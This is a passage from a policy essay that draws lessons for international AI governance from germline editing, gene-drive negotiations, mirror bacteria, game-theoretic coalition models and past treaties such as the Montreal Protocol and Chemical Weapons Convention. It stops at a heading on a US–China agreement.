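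Three differences limit what this implies for AI. The first is the harm from a single violation. He Jiankui exposed three children to unknown risks, and their descendants may inherit the changes, but the rest of the world was no less safe. Suppose that 500 teams could have done the experiment and one did. The norm held in 99.8% of cases, which is excellent if each violation harms a few people. But if each team independently has a 0.2% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. A norm that strong would still be inadequate if one violation could cause a worldwide disaster. (Gene drives come closer to that danger.)

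Parents also had a substitute for germline editing, because a clinic can test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and implant one without the disease. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant disease gene, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so five embryos give a 97% chance that at least one is unaffected. He Jiankui's patients had an alternative too. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* notes that existing techniques could already prevent fathers from passing on HIV. A company that gives up frontier AI has no comparable way to get most of what it wanted.

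The most important difference from AI is that no state saw a strategic advantage in germline editing. Grace's claim about competitiveness is doubtful here, because nobody has shown that editing can reliably produce more capable people. Intelligence depends on a great many genes, and an edited child would take about twenty years to become a scientist or a soldier. A government that abstained therefore lost almost nothing to one that did not. Frontier AI already brings in revenue and has military uses, so germline editing is little evidence of whether a norm can survive when there is much to gain by breaking it.

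The germline editing precedent may be more relevant to a later stage of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests nuclear-style controls if dangerous AI requires a lot of resources and equipment, and rules like those for genetic engineering if it is widely accessible. As training gets cheaper, AI of a given capability moves from the first category to the second. Governments would then have to rely on norms just as more people became able to break them.

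### Companies that want the rules changed

The safety argument against germline editing is getting weaker. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, can change a single letter of DNA, and two studies published in 2026 used it to edit human embryos more precisely than ever before. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier but now thinks it could one day have medical uses. Scientists still see significant obstacles to editing embryos safely.

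At least two American start-ups, Origin Genomics in New York and Preventive in San Francisco, are working on germline editing, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Origin is testing whether its gene-editing tools can correct disease mutations in stem cells from donated embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also names Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, now runs Origin. She promises independent oversight and hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban. The ban is a clause in an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

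Some demand for germline editing remains even where embryo selection is available. Nicole Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it with her husband, has a hereditary condition that causes bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, the couple had one healthy embryo, and she lost the pregnancy.

Some critics doubt that the companies would stop at disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that they are really in the business of "baby improvement". Tie denies that this is true of Origin. But Undark describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025 where people were openly interested in engineering smarter and stronger children. If that ever became possible, parents and perhaps governments would have a reason to compete. Start-ups with private investors also have less to fear from journals and grant committees than university scientists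 do.

The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo fears "genome-editing tourism". A country could legalise germline editing without other countries' consent, and its clinics could then treat patients from every country that forbids it.

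## What happened when every country was asked to agree on gene drives?

A gene drive could cross borders inside the animals that carry it, whereas patients would have to travel for germline editing. Campaigners therefore asked a treaty body that almost every state belongs to for a worldwide moratorium on releases.

### How one release could spread

An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly 100%, as News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains. In the usual design, the drive is a piece of DNA that includes instructions for CRISPR. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Almost all the mosquito's eggs or sperm then carry the drive.

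Suppose 1% of the mosquitoes in a large population carry a gene drive, all the mosquitoes mate at random, and carriers always pass the drive on. An offspring lacks the drive only if both its parents lacked it, which has a 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, chance of happening. So about 2% of the next generation carry the drive, then about 4% of the one after that, and so on.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
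|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of a normal gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Carriers of a gene drive | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 99% |

A drive released in fewer mosquitoes just takes longer to spread. If 0.01% of the mosquitoes carried the drive at the start, about half would carry it after 13 generations instead of six, and a mosquito generation lasts only weeks.

Real drives spread more slowly when they harm the animals that carry them. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, has built a drive that disrupts a mosquito gene called doublesex. Females with one copy of the drive can still lay eggs, but females that inherit it from both parents are sterile. As the drive becomes common, more females are sterile and the population collapses, though so far this has happened only in laboratory cages.

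Nobody could take back the altered genes after a release, and Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* notes that their spread across borders may be inevitable. If the drive does harm, keeping it out of the wild is a weakest-link problem, because one country's release could expose the others. But if it works as intended, a release could protect neighbouring countries from malaria. Governments disagreed about which case applied.

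### Two failed moratoriums

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). The United States is the only UN member that has not joined. The parties decide by consensus, as the NPT's review conferences do.

Campaigners first sought a moratorium on gene drives in December 2016, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cancún. Some countries supported them, but Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Brazil opposed even mentioning gene drives, according to the campaign site GMWatch. The text they all accepted, the Convention's 2016 decision *Synthetic biology*, mentions gene drives only briefly. It repeats an earlier call for caution about engineered organisms and notes that this call "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives".

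Andrea Crisanti, a parasitologist at Imperial College who works on gene drives against malaria, was relieved that the UN meeting rejected a moratorium, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. He had feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent field tests, and he expected opponents of gene drives to be better organised next time.

They tried again at Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018, with support from many environmental groups and opposition from dozens of scientists. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that the proposal was never likely to succeed because it needed the consent of countries friendly to biotechnology.

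Instead of a moratorium, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision 14/19, *Synthetic biology*, in 2018. It calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene drives, even in experiments, only under three conditions. Someone must have assessed the risks of the particular release. Measures to limit the harm must be in place, "as appropriate". The third condition is that, where appropriate, the consent or involvement of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect "is sought or obtained, where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation" (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).

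A government could meet that condition even if it asked for consent and didn't get it, or decided that its national circumstances made asking unnecessary. None of the three conditions requires a neighbouring state to agree, though some affected communities might live across a border.

The official text is a decision of the conference that "calls upon" governments without obliging them to do anything. Some reports made it sound stronger. Grens, for example, wrote in The Scientist that nations had signed a treaty. The decision addresses "Parties and other Governments", which includes the United States, and it does not bind even the countries that were present, so the American absence made little legal difference.

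Critics and supporters of gene drives both read the decision as favoring their side. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which had campaigned for a moratorium, praised it for putting controls on gene drives. Moloo (2018), another critic of the technology, called the new rules stringent. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), a coalition that supports the research, reads the decision as "a cautious but supportive approach". The need for consensus made these opposing readings likely, because governments that disagreed about whether anyone should ever release a gene drive could all accept a text that left each of them to decide.

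### The votes and decisions since 2018

The 2018 conference also set up an expert group on how to assess the risks of gene drives. GMWatch (2018) expected the group's guidance to take some years to write, and thought the wait might slow releases. Six years later, in 2024, the parties to the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed the finished guidance, which is voluntary, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. A separate expert group wanted further in-depth assessments of technologies that it thought needed precautionary action. According to the campaign group Third World Network, governments dropped that proposal after strong opposition and settled on a plan for training and sharing knowledge.

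In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, voted on two motions relevant to gene drives at the IUCN's congress. Motion 133 asked for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, which would have covered gene drives in wild mosquitoes. Motion 087 proposed a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology on its merits. The members rejected the moratorium and adopted the policy, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. The policy, as published by IUCN (2025), has sections on assessing risks and benefits and on obtaining consent.

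Consensus rules let a few governments stop a moratorium at the CBD. The IUCN congress decides by majority, so those rules cannot explain why a moratorium also lost a vote there. Even a draft of the moratorium motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), acknowledged that existing agreements and guidance provide a framework for managing the risks. Neither motion could have bound a state, so passing the moratorium would have sent little more than a strong signal.

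The CBD's parties returned to the subject in 2026, but left much unsettled at preparatory talks in Nairobi that August. The draft's first paragraph still offered a choice between "adopts" and "takes note of" (the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026)), and the parties had not agreed to note that there is no clear method for spotting new developments and assessing their effects. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* describes continuing disagreement about precaution and about how to watch for new technologies, but also repeated support for assessing each case separately.

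The parties then met in Yerevan in October and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of engineered organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). There is no sign that these decisions include a moratorium. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) has no heading for synthetic biology in its list of key outcomes, and it probably would if 196 parties had agreed to stop releases.

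### What has prevented a release so far?

Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. This does not show that ten years of negotiation prevented a release, because the developers were not ready to release anything during most of that time.

Part of the delay is technical. Researchers have to inject mosquito embryos with very fine needles soon after the eggs are laid, and few people know how to do it, according to News Ghana's *Inside the science*. They then study the colony over many generations, first in small cages and then in larger ones that imitate natural conditions. Laboratory results no longer seem to be the main obstacle. Target Malaria's doublesex drive controlled mosquito populations in large cages over a year. In December 2025 the same programme published a second design, which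 also makes most of the offspring male and which eliminated caged populations without producing resistance. Resistance could still appear in wild populations, which are much larger and more varied.

Target Malaria has also chosen to move slowly. It first released sterile male mosquitoes with no gene drive, in Burkina Faso in 2019. The next stage was a strain that produces mostly males, also without a drive. The group would consider testing a gene drive only after a controlled release of that strain, according to Vox's *Target Malaria’s scientists are working to rid Africa of an ancient plague*. Krystal Birungi, who works for the project in Uganda, promises that it will not release gene-drive mosquitoes without regulatory approval and agreement from the communities involved (Birungi (2025), in *Gene drive and mosquitoes*).

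These promises resemble the conditions in decision 14/19. The decision may have influenced the developers, or they may have made the same promises anyway because they need governments' permission to work. Critics doubt that the consent means much. Moloo objected that Target Malaria had obtained consent from only a handful of residents in Burkina Faso for experiments that would set a precedent worldwide.

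National governments have had the clearest effect. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's authorities suspended Target Malaria's work, and they later terminated the project. They cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that its team had complied with national law since 2012. Burkina Faso did not need any other government's consent, and it stopped the project before any gene drive had reached the country.

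But Burkina Faso's decision applies only in Burkina Faso. Uganda has allowed the import of the mostly male strain for contained studies. In Ghana, which borders Burkina Faso, the project is studying mosquitoes and their environment and talking to policymakers and communities. If Ghana one day approved a release, the drive could spread to Burkina Faso despite its refusal, so a country that wants to keep a drive out also depends on its neighbours not to release one.

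Of these influences, the text of decision 14/19 is therefore the one whose effect is hardest to establish. Nobody with a finished gene drive and a willing host government has yet wanted to release one, so whether the text would stop them is untested. That may change soon, since Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common.

### The cost of waiting

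Supporters of gene drives object to calling it a success that none has been released. The World Health Organization counted 282 million cases of malaria and 610,000 deaths in 2024. Nearly 595,000 of those deaths were in Africa (Barasa and Mukanga, 2026, *Africa's Malaria Fight Needs Stronger Local Research*), and progress against the disease has begun to stall. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, and nets and spraying need money and constant work, whereas a gene drive would maintain itself.

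Birungi cites a modelling study of 13 West African countries in which gene drives reduced malaria-carrying mosquitoes by 71% to 98%. If a drive could prevent a third of Africa's malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 200,000 more deaths. If there is only an even chance that it works, the expected number is still about 100,000 a year. On these figures, a government that blocks a release is also taking a large risk, although it is less likely to be blamed for the resulting deaths.

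This argument is strong against a long moratorium on a drive that is ready, but weaker against the moratoriums proposed in 2016 and 2018, when the drives did not yet work. A ban on releasing a drive at that stage would have delayed its use only if it also slowed the research, which Crisanti thought it would do by scaring funders away. The number of deaths the moratoriums would have caused depends mostly on whether he was right.

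The other side worries about irreversible damage. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a group monitoring biotechnology in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium on the research because fewer mosquitoes could have unpredictable effects on the environment. Early studies in Ghana are fairly reassuring, since the birds and bats that eat these mosquitoes also eat many other things. But that account comes from Birungi, whose employer wants to use the technology, and an African country making a decision that affects a whole region should not have to rely on a developer's word. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to own the data and assess the evidence themselves. He also asks who would be liable for any harm and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

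If each government could decide alone, the one most optimistic about gene drives would be the first to approve a release, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Requiring every government to agree would prevent this, but people would then have to live with malaria until the most pessimistic government approved.

### Scientists who asked not to proceed

Gene-drive developers are cautious about a technology they want to use. In December 2024, 38 scientists went further, asking in *Science* that nobody build mirror bacteria, which would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. The scientists feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not control them. An escape might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants around the world.

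Some members of the group had the skills to pursue the work. One, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Without waiting for a treaty, the group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Making them would take many specialised steps and a lot of money, so a few laboratories and funders could stop it by refusing to take part.

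It also helped that the scientists had little to give up. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, to continue. They also thought a complete mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so their request had hardly been tested by 2026. It will be harder to honour if the work becomes cheap enough for laboratories outside the original group to do.

### Where the control lay

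Almost every state took part in the CBD's talks on gene drives, but very few governments or organisations could have carried out a release or prevented one. The drives against malaria came from a small number of laboratories. Target Malaria's core funding came from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, so two private grant-makers in the United States, which is not a party to the convention, had more influence over the pace of the work than most of the convention's parties did. A field trial would also have needed a host government, and it could not have gone ahead if the laboratories, the funders or the host had refused.

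The universal talks were still useful because they gave countries without gene-drive laboratories a say and produced guidance that regulators can use when a developer applies for a permit. But although one release could affect everyone, the forum's members, which included nearly every country, called for caution and left each government to judge what that required. The resulting agreement constrained hardly anyone who could build a drive, despite the high participation.

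Restraint by a few developers has a weakness too. It lasted while few people had the necessary skills, the developers wanted local approval and no company stood to earn a fortune by releasing a gene drive first. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they have much stronger commercial reasons to go ahead than Target Malaria does, and a host government may want them to.

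## How do agreements that start small bring in the rest?

Almost every country took part in the talks on gene drives from the start. Governments can also begin with a small group that accepts real limits and tries to bring in the others. Whether the group grows depends on what a state gains by joining compared with what it gains by staying out.

### Why a small coalition stays small

No world court or police force can make a state join a treaty, or stop it from leaving. A treaty therefore lasts only if its members would rather stay than leave, and economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models how large such a treaty can be. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a later version of the model that requires little more than arithmetic.

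Suppose 20 identical states each choose whether to hold back. A state that holds back loses 10 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. If k states hold back, each of them gets 3k − 10 and every other state gets 3k. A state acting alone would lose 10 and gain only 3, so it doesn't hold back. If all 20 hold back, each gets 60 − 10 = 50.

Some of the states can now form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members jointly. In a coalition of three, each member would give up 10 by restraining itself, and the group would gain only 9 from that restraint, so none of the three does it. In a coalition of four, the group gains 12 from each member's restraint, so all four restrain themselves. Each member then gains 12 − 10 = 2, and each of the 16 outsiders gains 12 without giving up anything.

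This coalition is stable. If one member left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other three, so they would stop and the member that left would lose its payoff of 2. An outsider would do worse by joining, because as the fifth member it would get 15 − 10 = 5 instead of 12.

Larger coalitions unravel because the remaining members carry on when one leaves. If all 20 states have joined and one drops out, the other 19 still gain 47 each, so they continue, and the leaver gets 57 instead of 50. The next state then faces the same temptation. At every size above four, a state gains 7 by leaving, which is the 10 it saves minus the 3 it loses by giving up the benefit of its own restraint. The departures end at four members, because each knows the others would give up if it left.

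The 19 could threaten to give up too. If the deserter believed them, it would stay, since it would otherwise lose 50. But if the 19 states carried out the threat, each would lose 47, so they would do better to overlook the desertion. Barrett rules out threats that the parties would all want to renegotiate when the time came. This assumption matters a lot because the standard theorems about repeated games, which lack it, allow any number of patient players to cooperate. The assumption is reasonable for governments, which can always reopen talks.

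The size of the stable coalition depends on how much good each state's restraint does. In the table, restraint always costs 10.

| Benefit of one state's restraint to each state | Members of the stable coalition | Gain to each state if all 20 took part | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 110 | 10% |

Participation falls from nearly everyone when there is little to gain to almost nobody when there is a great deal to gain. Barrett finds more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can include the whole world only when the total gains are small. Depending on the problem, full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three countries or possible among 200.

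The result holds even if every state keeps its promises, so cheating does not explain it. Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop states from leaving can also stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. That is true only if the other members can see what the cheat is doing.

### A penalty that grows with the membership

The incentive to join changes if members can penalize outsiders. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, for instance by restricting trade. With m members, an outsider gets 3m − m, or 2m. If it joins, it gets 3(m + 1) − 10, or 3m − 7, so joining is better once there are more than 7 members.

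| Members already in | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 |
| 12 | 24 | 29 |
| 19 | 38 | 50 |

In an example with 20 states, a coalition of four is too small to attract a fifth member. Once eight have joined, every other state gains by joining, and each new member leaves those still outside worse off. The coalition grows to 20 and holds together, because a state that left would see its payoff fall from 50 to 38. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes how trade sanctions can turn participation into a coordination game, in which a state prefers to join if enough others do. In such a game, the coalition can also get stuck with too few members.

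A minimum participation clause helps to get past that point. If the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified it, a state can ratify early without restraining itself while the others decide. The trade penalty then gives the remaining twelve a reason to join. Without the trade penalty, the clause might still hold eight states together, if each believed that the treaty would lapse without its participation, but a ninth would get 17 by joining and 24 by staying out.

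In laboratory experiments, minimum participation rules worked very well when the best outcome required every player to take part. But when the best outcome required only some of them, players often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have benefited their members, apparently because they resented that others would benefit without contributing.

The number of members needed also depends on the penalty each can impose on outsiders. If each member imposes a penalty of p, joining becomes worthwhile once the number of members, m, exceeds 7/p. At a penalty of 0.5, the coalition needs 15 members before the rest follow. At a penalty of 2, it needs only four, and four states would have cooperated anyway. A coalition with enough power over outsiders can therefore start very small and still bring in everyone. Real states differ in this power, and a government that controls an essential part of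 the chip supply might have as much of it as ten governments that only buy chips.

Penalties usually hurt those who impose them, which makes threats less believable. Threats are weakest at the start, when the coalition most needs them. Suppose each member loses 0.5 for every outsider it penalises. With eight members and twelve outsiders, each member gives up 6 of its gain of 14. With 19 members and one outsider, each member gives up 0.5, while the outsider loses 19.

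Members are more willing to cut off trade with outsiders when they gain from doing so. Barrett gives the example of leakage, in which production moves from states that restrict it to states that don't. A trade ban then protects the members' industries and keeps outsiders from undoing their effort. Something similar could happen with AI if investment and researchers left the countries that had slowed down.

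Coercion also raises a question of fairness. Some countries may contribute to a problem without having any interest in solving it, and Barrett thinks it is acceptable to punish free riders but not every country that stays out. Payments can help, because a poor country that refuses to join after others have offered to cover its costs is easier to describe as a free rider.

### A club with a tariff

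In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus applied the idea to real economies. Under his scheme, members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a flat tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

His model divides the world into 15 regions and uses their output, emissions and trade in 2011. It tests 44 combinations of a carbon price, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and a tariff, from zero to 10%. For each combination, a computer starts with some set of members and picks a random group of regions that might join or leave. They do so if every region in the group would gain. The computer repeats this until it finds no such group.

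Without a tariff, no region joined. With a target carbon price of $25, a 2% tariff was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. With that target and middling tariffs, so few joined that the average price countries actually charged was lower than with the $50 target.

Nordhaus works through the American decision, assuming that the carbon price is $25 and all other rich countries are members. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

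| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total without the tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without the tariff but would be worth $44.1 billion with it. Most of that gain comes from taxing outsiders' goods, and that part depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Without that part, joining would still be worth $7.4 billion, but a modest trade war could wipe that out.

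The club struggles most with ambitious targets, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the loss from the tariff stays the same. An AI agreement that relied on a fixed penalty, such as restricted access to members' markets, would have the same problem. A penalty large enough to get a government to report incidents might be far too small to make it give up frontier AI.

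Nordhaus also started his simulation with the industrialised countries that had accepted emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but without a tariff on outsiders. The coalition collapsed every time. The real Kyoto Protocol had a minimum participation clause but no penalty on outsiders. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the United States stayed out, and that China and India joined only because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions. After the American refusal, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests before they would ratify. They got it, so the treaty kept both countries by requiring less of them. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still 30% above its target.

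Nordhaus says his club, like physics in a vacuum, will never exist in its pure form. Trade law would have to change to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation, and he warns of the danger to an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. His simulations are good evidence that a modest penalty can make joining the better choice for a country, but weaker evidence that governments would agree to impose the penalty.

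### Five agreements that tried to grow

The nuclear treaties relied heavily on two superpowers. Five other agreements give a better idea of how entry rules and penalties work when no state or pair of states dominates.

| Agreement | Entry threshold | Treatment of outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption | No trade with members in the restricted chemicals | Every UN member joined; production of the main chemicals ended |
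| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states | Limits on trade in listed chemicals | 193 members; Syria violated it |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 22 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | No penalty | 187 members by 2024; secret Soviet programme |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Any 40 states | No penalty | More than 160 members; great powers outside; withdrawals since 2025 |
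| Financial Action Task Force (1989) | None; the G7 countries set it up | Public lists of countries with weak controls | About 40 members; most of the world has promised to follow its standards |

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Whether it took effect depended on how much of these chemicals its members consumed as well as how many countries joined, so eleven small countries could not have brought it into force. The threshold therefore measured how much of the problem the treaty covered, which is also what matters for an AI agreement.

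Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade in CFCs, or in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, until joining was almost unavoidable. Members never had to carry out the threat of trade restrictions against outsiders. The threat also helped keep members compliant. When Russia said it might not comply, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the hint worked.

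Poorer countries got easier deadlines at first, and a fund covered their costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. They phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol was also an easy case. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs existed, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that acting alone would have been worthwhile for some influential states, which is never true in Barrett's model. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* reports some doubt about how much the treaty sped up the cuts. The treaty's trade clause probably did most to bring in countries that had little to lose by joining, and Nordhaus's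 results suggest that penalties work best on such countries.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies, which did not want to lose export markets, pressed the Senate to approve it, and the United States ratified it days before it took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. But joining does not guarantee compliance. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and kept using chemical weapons. Members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russia shielded it with vetoes in the UN Security Council.

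The Biological Weapons Convention attracted almost as many members without any penalty, partly because it requires so little of them and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the three states whose ratification the treaty needed, and while a member it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, as the programme was called, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox in huge quantities. Western governments learned of its scale only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. The treaty formally covered the most dangerous capable actor from the beginning, but that actor was in practice a holdout, and other members could not penalise it for conduct they could not see.

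Canada and other middle-sized states led the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids antipersonnel landmines. They went ahead without the United States, Russia, China and India. They hoped that stigma would affect the great powers too, and to some extent it did, since legal exports of these mines have nearly stopped. But Russia has laid large numbers of them in Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five. Most other members have stayed. A holdout's conduct mattered most to the countries that might have to fight it, so an AI treaty without one of the great powers might lose that power's rivals first.

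The Financial Action Task Force, a club of governments rather than a treaty, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members include the main financial centres. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks around the world then check payments involving those countries more carefully or refuse them. Private companies therefore do much of the enforcing, at little cost to the members. In 2000 and 2001 the group listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 all had changed enough to be removed. Three of them, Russia, Israel and Indonesia, later became members, although the group suspended Russia in 2023.

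This is the clearest case of a small club changing what outsiders do, but a government can pass a law against money laundering without enforcing it well. The lists also have little effect on North Korea, which is already largely cut off from international banking, because a club can only threaten to withhold what an outsider still gets from it. An AI coalition could put the same pressure on frontier developers outside it as long as they bought its chips, rented its data centres or sold to its customers.

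### How often do treaties work?

Five cases chosen for their interest are weak evidence about treaties in general. Steven Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 synthesis of 224 studies, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found that most treaties did not achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance, which consistently did. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to make the other kinds of treaty more effective.

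Both findings fit the model. Countries can deny outsiders access to their markets or banks, but they cannot deny them a safer climate. Trade and finance agreements therefore have a built-in penalty for staying out, but other agreements have to add one. The evidence on enforcement is only suggestive, because governments may accept enforcement most readily in treaties they already intend to keep.

Barrett describes an older dispute that involves the same problem. States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes inferred from this that treaties rarely need sanctions. The political scientist George Downs and two colleagues replied that compliance is high because states avoid agreements that would require them to change much, so a good compliance record may only show that the treaty required little. Barrett's model supports them on that point,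 since deep cooperation can fail even among states that always keep their word.

Selection bias also affects the usual list of technologies that humanity has restrained. People mostly cite cases that ended in a treaty or a taboo, and such cases are more common when the technology was of little use to begin with. Chemical and biological weapons, CFCs and germline editing all had substitutes.

Suppose that governments have tried to restrain 100 technologies, 60 of little use and 40 very valuable, and that they succeeded with 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. Then 48 of their 52 successes would involve technologies of little use. Anyone who used the overall success rate of 52% to estimate the chance of restraining a very valuable technology would overestimate it about fivefold.

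People also forget the programmes that governments quietly abandoned, as Maas points out about nuclear weapons, and this creates the opposite bias. Both errors can occur at once, because restraint may be more common than most people think but less common for technologies as valuable as AI. The few cases in which states gave up something they badly wanted are therefore better evidence than a long list of easy ones.

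### Where AI does not fit the model

In Barrett's model, each additional member makes every state better off by the same amount. Preventing an uncontrollable AI may be more like a weakest-link good. Suppose each of the 20 states gets 60 if all of them hold back and nothing if even one does not. Holding back still lowers a state's payoff by 10.

Full cooperation is then stable without any penalty. If one state leaves, the other 19 have no reason to keep contributing, so they stop, and the state that left loses its 50. A clause requiring all 20 to join also becomes credible, because the other 19 would prefer not to proceed alone. For a danger of this kind, there is some logic to the all-or-nothing threshold that has kept the nuclear test ban out of force.

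But a small coalition gains nothing by going first. Even nineteen states that hold back lose 10 each if the last one builds. If each member again penalises outsiders by 1, a state is better off joining only after eleven others are in, rather than eight. At that point the eleven are worse off than if they had never started, so they would need to be confident that the rest would follow.

A reluctant state can also do far more damage in the weakest-link version than in Barrett's. Suppose one government doubts the danger altogether and would lose 30 by giving up the technology. Even with all the others in the coalition, it would rather accept a penalty of 19 than join. Its absence leaves each of the others with 47 instead of 50 in Barrett's version, and with nothing in the weakest-link version.

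AI probably lies between these two cases, because partial restraint can reduce the number of risky projects and gain time even if it cannot rule out a disaster. But nobody knows where the point of no return is, and this makes agreement harder. In climate experiments, people are more likely to cooperate when they know the threshold for catastrophe. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that uncertainty may have to fall to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before people cooperate to avoid crossing it. Estimates of how much computing power superintelligence would take are far less precise than that.

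Holdouts from an AI agreement also gain something that Barrett's basic model leaves out. In that model, an outsider benefits from others' restraint but does not become more powerful than they are. An AI developer that keeps going while its rivals stop may take their customers, and its government may gain a military lead. If each member's restraint gives an outsider an extra benefit of 1 in this way, that benefit cancels a penalty of 1, and joining is not worthwhile however many members there are.

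In these models, outsiders can always carry on if they accept the penalty, but an AI developer that cannot get chips may be unable to carry on at all. This difference favours a small coalition. If a few states can cut off the chip supply, they do not have to make joining attractive to everyone, at least until outsiders can make enough chips of their own.

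## Would an agreement between the United States and China be enough?

The United States and China have authority over all nine companies at or near the frontier, and about 82% of the world's AI compute is located in the two countries. An agreement between them could therefore bind almost every frontier developer. The most detailed case for starting with these two powers is a draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025.

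### What the two would have to accept

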